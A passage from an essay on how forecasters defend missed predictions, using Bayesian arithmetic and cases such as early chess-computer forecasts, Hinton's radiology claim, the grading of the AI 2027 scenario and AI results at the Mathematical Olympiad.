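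These figures apply while nobody knows whether funding collapsed, and finding out can matter more than the original estimate. If the records show that funding held up, confidence in the theory should fall to 25%. If they show that it collapsed, confidence should rise slightly, to 75%, because a collapse made a miss more likely under the forecaster's theory than under the rival's. Once the collapse is known, how improbable it had seemed doesn't matter, provided that both theories made it equally improbable. If the rival's theory also made a miss 90% likely after a collapse, confidence should stay at 70%.

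The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the Bayesian approach to this problem. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that it doesn't help anyone decide which hypothesis to blame, though scientists regularly do decide. She relies instead on tests that would be likely to expose an error if there were one. Her criticism applies to a forecaster who relies on prior opinions without checking the funding figures. It has less force against one who uses the calculation to decide what to check, since a gap between 25% and 75% is a good reason to look.

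*The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* points out that a successful prediction can also depend on a false assumption. The milestone might arrive as predicted because investors spent far more than the forecaster assumed, even though the theory overestimated what each dollar would buy. Anyone who examines the funding after a miss should also examine it after a hit.

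Forecasters could try to protect themselves by building more exceptions into their theories from the start. Suppose the forecaster in the original example allows for so many obstacles that the milestone has only a 50% chance even if the theory is right. A miss then lowers confidence in the theory only to about 63%, but a hit raises it to 80% instead of 86%. The extra caution is reasonable if the obstacles are real. *Evidence and Elimination* describes this trade-off as a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. It uses the trade-off to give a mathematical basis to Lakatos's distinction between research programs that make progress and those that only explain away their failures.

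### When experts have no numbers

One objection is that hardly any experts have such numbers in mind. A historian of the Soviet Union has a sense of how the Party worked but doesn't assign 70% confidence to one theory and 30% to another. If a psychologist asks for figures, the historian's answers may be little more than guesses, and it seems unfair to call someone irrational for not following a formula based on them.

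People can put numbers on events. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied more than 400,000 probability forecasts that volunteers made on almost 500 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers could revise their forecasts until each question closed. The most accurate made frequent, small revisions, while the less skilled tended to re-enter their first estimate or make large, infrequent changes. If the numbers had been arbitrary, the way people revised them would not have reliably indicated their accuracy.

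This finding gives little support to the hedgehogs, who also made small changes. The volunteers were responding to daily news about questions that were still open, and those who made small revisions did better because their first forecasts were better. The hedgehogs were responding to the final result of a prediction about which they had often been very confident.

Still, forecasting an event is easier than estimating how likely it would be under a theory one rejects. In a reputational bet, the expert makes that estimate on the rival's behalf and may misrepresent what the rival thinks. The tournament shows that people can give useful probabilities for events, but not how well they can estimate an event's probability under a particular theory.

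Rough numbers are often enough. The size of the change depends on how many times more likely the miss was under the rival's theory than under the forecaster's own, which in the first example was 3.5 times (70% against 20%). If a forecaster who starts at 70% confidence can say only that the miss was two to five times more likely under the rival's theory, that confidence should fall to between 32% and 54%. The foxes' 52% is within that range, while the hedgehogs' 64% is well above it.

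An observer can also work backward from how much a forecaster's belief changed to how much weight the forecaster gave the miss. A forecaster whose confidence in a theory drops from 70% to 64% has in effect treated the miss as only 1.3 times as likely under the rival's theory as under their own. Even forecasters who have never thought in probabilities can say whether they believe that. They would find it hard to agree if they had publicly said beforehand that the milestone was nearly certain on their theory and doubtful on the rival's.

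## "The date was wrong, but it is still coming"

Forecasters who use the off-on-timing defense say that only the date of their forecast was wrong, as Tetlock's specialists did when Canada did not break up as they had expected.

This defense is the hardest to refute because it is about an open-ended future. If the forecaster gives no new date, every further year without the event is compatible with the claim.

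A forecaster can keep moving the date without making excuses. Suppose an event has a 7% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. It then has about a 52% chance of happening within ten years. An honest forecaster would say "probably within ten years" today, and would say the same in ten years' time if nothing had happened. But that forecaster couldn't also say that the event was getting closer. People who forecast AI milestones usually do say this, because they expect each advance to build on the last, and that kind of progress should be visible before the milestone arrives.

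### What a lapsed date does to a forecast

Take a forecaster who spreads the probability of a milestone over three periods. The date 2025 then passes without it.

| When the milestone arrives | Before | After the miss |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | 40% | 0% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 30% | 50% |
| Later or never | 30% | 50% |

The miss rules out the first row, which leaves 60 percentage points. The forecaster divides each remaining figure by 0.6 so that they add up to 100% again. The two figures stay equal because the miss alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

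The chance of the milestone arriving by 2030 has fallen from 70% to 50%, even though the forecaster now gives 2026 to 2030 a higher chance than before. If 10 of the 30 points in the last row stood for "never," that possibility has grown from 10% to about 17%. In that case, an honest forecaster can still say that the milestone is coming, but with about 83% confidence, down from 90%. People who use the timing defense seldom mention this drop in confidence.

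The miss also moves the forecaster's median, the date by which the milestone has an even chance of having arrived. If the 30% for 2026 to 2030 is spread evenly over those years, the median moves more than three years, from around September 2027 to the end of 2030. Yet the forecaster has learned only that the milestone did not arrive by the end of 2025. The forecaster could have announced this change in advance, but a critic who saw only the two medians might take it for an excuse.

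In practice, forecasters also know how far the work has come, and this should change the even split. More of the probability belongs in 2026 to 2030 if researchers have completed most of the steps toward the milestone, and more belongs in the last row if they have completed hardly any.

A forecaster who was certain of 2025 can't do this calculation, because they gave no probability to any other year. Any later date they give is a new forecast that needs its own argument.

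### Chess in forty years instead of ten

In November 1957 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a talk on what he and the computer scientist Allen Newell expected from computers. They published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. One of their predictions was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion," unless the rules barred it from competing.

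The deadline passed in 1967. That year's best-known chess program, MIT's Mac Hack, played in amateur tournaments at roughly the level of a club player. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue never held the official title, but in substance the prediction had come true. It took almost 40 years instead of ten, so its slip factor (the time an event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed) was about 4.

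It is less clear that Simon and Newell were wrong only about the timing. They expected computers to succeed through heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program examine a few promising moves, much as a person does. In the 1970s the leading programs improved when their programmers gave up this kind of selection and had them search every legal move to a certain depth. Deep Blue took this much further, using special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second. Its builders also worked with grandmasters to give it chess knowledge, so heuristics did play a part, but most of the gain came from computing speed. The timing defense therefore works for the outcome Simon and Newell predicted, but Deep Blue's victory is only weak evidence that they understood how a computer would win.

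Nobody defending the forecast in 1967 could have known this. In 1968 the computer scientist John McCarthy made the claim testable by betting the Scottish chess player David Levy that a computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, so the renewed ten-year forecast failed even against a player much weaker than the world champion.

By the 1980s, chess programs were competing regularly against rated human players, and their ratings had been climbing for years. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended that trend and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000. The measured rate of improvement gave him better evidence than Simon and Newell, who had no such measurement in 1957.

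Their talk also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, which again gives a slip factor of about 4. But a mathematician had thought of the conjecture, and few people outside the field had heard of it. A stricter judge might wait for a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the slip factor by this standard is almost 7, so we can't say how late a prediction was without a rule for resolving it.

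### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists," because a computer could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. He added that it might take ten years. The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in late 2026.

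The *New York Times* asked Hinton about the forecast in May 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, then employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton replied that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that within a few years AI and radiologists together would interpret most medical images.

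Hinton's defense is reasonable for image analysis. Neural networks did improve as they learned from more scans. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, a Google system read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. In a later Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual method and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Both studies concern one disease and one kind of scan, while a radiologist reads many kinds, so progress was slower and patchier than Hinton expected, though it was the kind he had described.

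His advice about training also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once computers could read scans well. That assumption was a gap in his reasoning, separate from the wrong date, because radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors on which scan to order, and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Cheaper and faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. Better image analysis might eventually reduce the number of radiologists, but accuracy on mammograms doesn't show when or whether it will.

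The 2025 version also predicts a different outcome. In it, radiologists remain but work faster with AI, so a hospital that expects this has no reason to stop training new ones. Its timeframe of "a few years" sets no date by which the prediction would have failed.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

The AI forecast whose timing has been measured most carefully is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on April 3, 2025. It describes step by step how AI might automate coding in early 2027, then take over AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Superintelligent here means far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The central idea is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat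 later.

In early December 2026, the predicted dates for automated coding and superintelligence were still ahead, but the dates for many smaller predictions had passed. For example, the scenario had an AI system scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score at that point was 74.5%, up from a starting point of 72%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. By the end of 2025, the best score was 81%.

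Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote the scenario with three others and now work at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In February 2026 the group published its own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The method has four steps:

1. Write a detailed scenario with numbers and dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
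4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

The result is the pace of progress, the measured speed of events divided by the speed the forecast implied. The group put it at about 65%. At the beginning of May 2025, the first full month after publication, the start of 2027 was 20 months away. At 65% of the forecast speed, 20 months of progress takes about 31 months (20 ÷ 0.65), so the events forecast for January 2027 move to around December 2027. Superintelligence, forecast for the end of 2027, was 32 months away. That becomes about 49 months, which moves it to mid-2029.

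This calculation assumes that the pace will stay the same. The group doubted this because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When it allowed for the slowdown, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Step 3 also requires judging whether events are still unfolding in the way the scenario describes, which can't be settled by arithmetic. Slowing the scenario down makes sense only if they are. If automated coding turned out not to speed up research much, the later events might never happen, however far their dates were pushed back.

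### Disputes over the grade

The 65% is an average over very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late. The group averaged the results within each category of prediction and then combined those averages, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered a less useful sign of progress than what the models could do.

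One of the most important measures comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that led to automated coding in March 2027. It was only 66% as fast as in a graph the forecasters had published with the scenario, because the graph contained an error. Readers in 2025 had seen the graph, so it is fair to hold the forecasters to it, but the model is a better guide to whether their theory was right.

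AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the group had concluded that its initial estimate of this effect was too high. If a forecast starts too high but has the growth rate about right, progress will look slow for a while, and stretching the whole schedule would be the wrong correction.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late, but the SWE-bench prediction was still unfulfilled in December. Even a month's delay is large relative to the roughly five months the scenario had allowed for these predictions. They took almost six, so progress was a little over 80% as fast as predicted.

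In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to roughly 70–90%. A grade of 75% lengthens the 20 months to 27 and puts automated coding in mid-2027. A grade of 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, lengthens them to 33 months and puts it in early 2028.

Some of the increase may come from a change in what they counted. They removed the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. The August figure therefore can't simply be compared with the February one, though it is reasonable to want a measure of recent progress. However, their largest error, about how much attention the public would give AI, lowered the grade even though it has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

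### How the forecasters' own dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland also revised their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earlier dates in this table come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
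| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier |

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was already a year later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though."

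Time passing without AGI explains only a little of this. Kokotajlo had given AGI only a small chance of arriving in 2025, so its absence should have moved his median only slightly, but his median moved by more than three years during the year. He had changed his mind about how AI would develop. In December the group built a new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, in large part because it had AI speeding up research less before coding was fully automated.

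The dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously thought that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months, and Lifland every four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his requirement for automated coding from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

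These changes count in the forecasters' favor, because someone who was only protecting a theory would probably move the date later whenever it came close. Kokotajlo's decision to lower the amount of progress he thought necessary is more open to criticism, because he made it after seeing a particular result, and that kind of change is hard for others to check.

The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the 2025 scenario didn't reach until five months later. They now thought AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who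 then expected faster progress than the others did, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

They didn't present this as a success for their model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had assigned less than a 4% chance to so much acceleration by November, and they listed possible reasons it had been wrong. The model they adopted in December 2025 had predicted smaller speedups of this kind than the original one. When they moved their dates later, they had weakened the part of the theory that METR's estimate now seemed to support.

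Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people who adopted the new dates had read too much into METR's findings. METR had studied the automation of AI research, which many people with later dates already expected. Those with later dates doubt that an automated researcher would quickly become better than humans at everything else, since it might lack data from other fields. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration without any feedback loop.

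He also objects to the idea that AI makes Anthropic's researchers many times faster. Staff had reported a 12-fold speedup in informal polls, which METR itself treated as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of 7 to account for the acceleration. He now calculates that if 7 were right, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 leaves out any speedup the older model already provided. The true figure is probably between 1.3 and 7.

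In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is a middle position. He thinks many people who changed their dates after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the companies were already describing the same acceleration.

### When the timing defense is sound

A forecaster who says an event is late but still coming should be able to point to leading indicators (things that change before the event happens) that have moved as predicted, as computer chess ratings did in the 1980s. The indicators also have to distinguish the forecaster's theory from its rivals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a forecasting survey, points out that people can expect AGI late for different reasons. Some expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others expect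 them to rise quickly but think scores are a poor measure of how close AGI is. Fast progress on benchmarks is evidence against the first view but hardly any against the second.

Revenue and benchmark scores are therefore weak support for the most dramatic part of AI 2027's forecast. Todd notes that in September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, when the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion. That figure could support just as well a forecast that AI would become a very profitable tool with no feedback loop. The speed of AI research is a much better indicator, because the loop requires it to rise. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, which is why so much of the November dispute was about it.

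The slip factor should also be stable. If each part of a forecast takes about one and a half times as long as predicted, it is reasonable to stretch the rest by the same amount. The grades for AI 2027 give these slip factors:

| Assessment | Pace | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review, predictions for August 2025 | just over 80% | 1.2 |
| February 2026, averaged by category | 58–66% | 1.5–1.7 |
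| February 2026, averaged by prediction | 75–84% | 1.2–1.3 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | 1.1–1.4 |
| November 2026, AI's effect on research speed only | about 125% | 0.8 |

The last row follows from the five-month lead, since 19 months after publication AI was having the effect that the scenario predicted after 24. Until August the slip factors stayed within a fairly narrow range, considering how much the methods differed. The November figure falls outside that range, but it measures only one thing, while the others are averages of many, and it depends on an estimate that METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical speed. It is too early to conclude that the whole scenario is now running ahead of schedule.

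A slip factor from one group of forecasters or one kind of task may not apply to another. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, events that AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months, a slip factor of 1 to 3. Most other forecasters had predicted dates that were too late. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, and AI solved it in less than two years. Assuming that AI forecasts always slip would have pushed that prediction even later.

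If a slip factor is stable, the forecaster should build it into the next date. A forecaster whose last three predictions each took twice as long as expected to come true is ignoring that record if they set a fourth date by the same method.

The new date must also be specific enough that the prediction can be proved wrong. McCarthy's bet had such a date, unlike Hinton's "few years". A defense without one can still turn out to be true, as it did for people who kept believing in chess computers after 1967. But without a specific date, other people can't tell whether a forecaster is early or wrong.

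The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues gives the end of 2027 as the date for AI that can replace a company's AI researchers. They define this as when the company would rather dismiss all those researchers than give up AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders will have to estimate which it would prefer. The group also gives AI that can do all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. Those odds are close enough to even that neither outcome would be strong evidence against them.

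Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group could use this assumption to excuse a missed prediction, since Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But the group has already limited how much it can blame on that delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new model in its research, and Lifland estimates that continuing this practice will push back the automated researcher by about two weeks. If there is still no such researcher by the middle of 2028 and companies have done nothing more to slow down, these measures will, by these estimates, explain less than a month of the forecast's error.

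## "It nearly happened" and "something unforeseeable intervened"

In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. A year later he wrote that the software still looked likely to be ready in 2020, and that the big unknown was whether regulators would approve it. If the taxis failed to appear, he could already defend his prediction by saying that they had nearly arrived (a close call) or that regulators had held them up (an outside shock).

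Forecasters often use these defenses together because each makes the other more believable. If a result was close, something small could have tipped it, and if only an outside event prevented the outcome, it must otherwise have been about to happen. But the defenses need different evidence. Showing that the outcome nearly happened requires a measure of how close it came, while showing that a shock prevented it requires evidence that the shock came at the right time and was large enough to do so.

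### Three claims in a close call

Someone who says that an outcome nearly happened may mean any of three things:

- The result was near the threshold.
- A small change would have reversed it.
- That change was likely.

Someone whose lottery ticket is numbered one above the winning number came no closer to winning than anyone else who lost. A tiny difference in the draw would have made that ticket win, but that difference was no more likely than one that favored any other losing ticket.

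All three claims hold for Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, and anyone can check them. Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty* gives the official count, in which the No side won 50.58% of about 4.67 million valid votes, a majority of 54,288. Yes would have won if 27,145 No voters, or one in 172 of everyone who cast a valid vote, had switched sides.

Opinion had moved by much more than that during the campaign. Cloutier's *The Quebec Referendum* describes four turning points, including a September 24 speech in which Claude Garcia, a No committee official, said his side had to do more than win. Support for Yes rose after the popular separatist Lucien Bouchard became its chief negotiator in early October, and several late polls put it ahead. With opinion so unsettled, a further shift of just over half a percentage point was quite possible. The shift could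 as easily have gone the other way and given No a comfortable win.

Some changes that look small were still unlikely. Officials rejected 86,501 ballots in the referendum, far more than the winning margin, but about 81% of them would have had to be Yes votes to change the result. The Chief Electoral Officer investigated unusually high rejection rates in three districts. No won between 62% and 73% of the valid votes in each, so counting the rejected ballots there would probably have increased its lead.

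In Tetlock's study, specialists who had expected Canada to break up and specialists who had expected it to survive both thought secession had nearly happened. The Soviet specialists disagreed about whether the coup had nearly succeeded. The vote count in the Quebec referendum probably explains the difference, since nobody has a comparable figure for how many soldiers in Moscow were ready to support the plotters.

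Even so, the referendum only partly supports the defense of the forecasters who wrongly predicted that Canada would break up. The ballot asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. A narrow Yes would have led to negotiations, and the federal government might have disputed the result. The vote shows how close Yes came to winning, but not how likely Canada was to break up if Yes had won.

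### The gamblers' excuse and the symmetry test

The specialists who were right about Canada accepted that the result had been close. People who have just won a bet are often less willing to do that. In *Biased Evaluation and Persistence in Gambling* (1983), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked why gamblers keep betting when they lose money. He suspected that they accept wins at face value and treat losses as near wins.

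In his first experiment, people who bet on professional football recorded their thoughts about the results. He told them this would improve their betting later in the season, according to *Seeing Losses Differently From Wins*, a post on the investing blog Novel Investor. The gamblers spent more time explaining losses than wins. They often blamed a loss on a fluke, such as an injured player or a terrible decision by the referee, while their comments on wins tended to reinforce the result. Three weeks later, they also remembered their losses better than their wins, so forgetting does not explain why they kept betting.

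In two further experiments, Gilovich drew some bettors' attention to a fluke play that had been critical in a game. This affected people who had bet on the losing team more than those who had bet on the winner. But a critical fluke makes the result a poor guide to which team was better, whichever team a person backed, so it should make the winning bettors less confident by about as much as it reassures the losing ones.

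A calculation shows how the gamblers' habit inflates confidence. Suppose a bettor thinks a team is six points better than its opponent, and a friend thinks it is six points worse. The bettor starts out 50% confident in his own view. Suppose also that luck adds or subtracts a random number of points, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on the bettor's view by e^(m/12), where m is the team's winning margin, negative if it loses.

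| Result | Confidence, using the margin | Confidence, using only who won |
|---|---|---|
| Loses by 20 | 16% | 31% |
| Loses by 1 | 48% | 31% |
| Wins by 1 | 52% | 69% |
| Wins by 20 | 84% | 69% |

A bettor who judges by the margin learns almost nothing from a one-point game, whoever wins, while one who judges only by the result learns more. If either starts at 50% confidence, one narrow win and one narrow loss leave them at 50%. Gilovich's gamblers combined the two methods. If they raise their confidence fully after a narrow win but treat a narrow loss as a near win, one of each leaves them 67% confident.

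We can therefore test any close-call defense by checking whether the forecaster also discounts narrow successes. This symmetry test requires only that the forecaster judge hits and misses by the same method, so people can apply it without agreeing on how much a close result should count.

A forecaster who looks for bad luck after every miss should also look for good luck after every hit, but need not find equal amounts of each. A star player's injury may have decided the game a team lost, while nothing similar happened in the game it won. A forecaster who has made only one prediction has no narrow success to compare with the miss, but a critic can still ask whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from a rival.

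Experience doesn't seem to remove this kind of optimism. For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor collected weekly predictions from American football fans during the 2008 season. The fans had incentives to be accurate and plenty of feedback, but they were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. The paper mentions Tetlock's "almost right" finding as one reason people may fail to learn from feedback, but it does not show how much of the fans' optimism this explains.

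### One point short of gold

A near miss can also be evidence about the future. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of the company's systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. Someone who had predicted an AI gold medal by 2024 could have said that it nearly happened.

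One more point would have changed the result, and so would a lower threshold. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page shows that 28 points would have been enough for gold in seven of the 20 contests from 2005 to 2024, including 2021, when the cut-off was only 24. But a low cut-off usually means the problems were hard, so the systems might have scored less in those years.

It is less clear that one more point was likely. Students can earn points for an incomplete solution, but AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and it either found a complete proof or did not. The systems earned full marks on four problems and none on the other two, both in combinatorics. In practice they were probably a whole problem short of gold, and their next likely score was 35. They also took up to three days on some problems, after people had translated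 them into formal language, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours. Under the students' rules, the systems would have been further from a medal.

The score still measured an ability that was improving quickly. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a new Google system that solved five of the six problems within the time limit in July 2025, scoring 35. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the olympiad's coordinators graded them. An OpenAI system also scored 35. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect score by an AI, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to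 achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

Anyone who concluded from the 2024 score that AI was close to a gold medal was therefore right. The evidence that AlphaProof's formal method was close is weaker, because Google won gold the next year with a different method.

A close result helps predict the next one only when the score reflects something that lasts. In *The effects of near wins and near losses on self-perceived personal luck*, Wohl and Enzle (2003) had people play a game of chance in which everyone won the same modest amount. Those who had narrowly escaped a big loss felt luckier than those who had narrowly missed a big win, although a near miss in such a game has no bearing on the next turn. Quebec is a harder case because support for the Yes side rose from about 40% in a 1980 referendum to 49% in 1995, a trend that suggested it would win the next one. Quebec has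 not held a third referendum in the three decades since. By contrast, the AI systems' successors retained their mathematical ability, and companies had strong reason to try again the following summer.

### Discounting a narrow success

The 2025 systems scored 35, exactly the cut-off for gold, so their result is a good case for the symmetry test. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave it at least 16%. The medal was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure, so it favored his view. A defender of Christiano could reply that the systems had no point to spare, but would also have to accept that AI missed gold by a single point in 2024, under easier conditions. A defender of Yudkowsky could not call the 2024 result nearly a gold and then treat the 2025 one as decisive.

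Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a better reason than the margin for discounting the success. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, with higher numbers for harder problems. In 2025, the AI systems solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one rated 50. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 exam therefore could not show whether the new systems had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. Some publicly available models could already solve problems of medium difficulty, so Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed greater reliability more than new ability.

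The same argument limits what a skeptic could conclude from the failure on the last problem. Only two other olympiad problems since 2000 had been rated so high, and failing such a problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress. RedNote's perfect score a year later does not refute this argument, which was about how little the 2025 exam could measure. But it would have surprised anyone who thought the 2025 medals were a lucky result that AI would struggle to repeat.

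### Nearness without a scale

In July 2020, Musk said that Tesla was very close to level 5 autonomy, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He gave no measure of how close, so his claim can't be used to check whether Tesla was any closer a year later or whether a rival was ahead. The olympiad, by contrast, has a score, a cut-off and a new exam every year, so people who disagree about what 28 points meant can still agree on the number.

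A scale can also mislead by making a large gap look small. Suppose a self-driving car completes 99% of its ten-mile trips without needing help. On average, it fails once every 1,000 miles. American drivers have about one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. Most of the car's failures would not cause a crash, but it may still have to become many times more reliable before it can do without a driver. An engineer who looks at the 99% might honestly believe the work is nearly finished.

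Claims that general AI is only one or two breakthroughs away have the same weakness. Unless the forecaster names the breakthroughs, others can't check how many have happened or say how long each should take.

### When something intervenes

An event should excuse a failed prediction only if the forecaster could not reasonably have allowed for it and it was large enough to account for the delay. It should also have arisen independently of what the theory was predicting. For example, a forecaster can't blame slow progress on an event that slow progress caused.

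Saying that something unforeseeable intervened is a weaker excuse than it seems. Suppose a forecast depends on avoiding 20 misfortunes, such as a war, a financial crash or a fire at an important factory, and each independently has a 2% chance of happening before the deadline. The chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The forecaster could not have known which misfortune to expect but should have allowed for a one-in-three chance that something would go wrong. A shock can excuse a forecaster for not predicting that particular event, but not for calling the outcome certain.

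#### Too few researchers, too little computing power

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in his 1967 book *Computation* that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation." He also advised the makers of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer called HAL talks and reasons much like a person. In 2001, Minsky gave a talk on why there was still no HAL. He said researchers had neglected central problems, such as common-sense reasoning, in favor of neural networks and other fashionable methods. In 2003 he told an audience in Boston that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s."

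Few people did work on common sense, but Minsky led one of the field's main laboratories and was better placed than almost anyone to see where researchers were going. Researchers also tend to leave problems they can't make progress on, so the shortage may have been a result of the difficulty he had underestimated. Later events also count against his explanation. Large neural networks can now answer everyday questions that defeated the programs of his time, so one of the methods he called a distraction from common sense turned out to be useful for it. A bigger effort on common sense might also have worked, but the record gives little reason to think so.

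The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed a lack of computing power. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he wrote that from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program ran at about one million instructions per second. Computers became much cheaper over those years, but laboratories bought more machines instead of more powerful ones.

Moravec's numbers can be used to estimate how much the shortage could explain. Suppose the power available to each program had doubled every two years from 1967, when Minsky made his forecast, to 1997. Fifteen doublings would have increased it about 33,000 times, to 33 billion instructions per second. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 trillion, about 3,000 times as many. He wasn't trying to defend Minsky's forecast, and his figures suggest that the shortage of computing power was real but too small to explain the miss.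 A much more efficient program might have needed less power than the brain, but then computing power would not have been the main obstacle.

#### Lost funding

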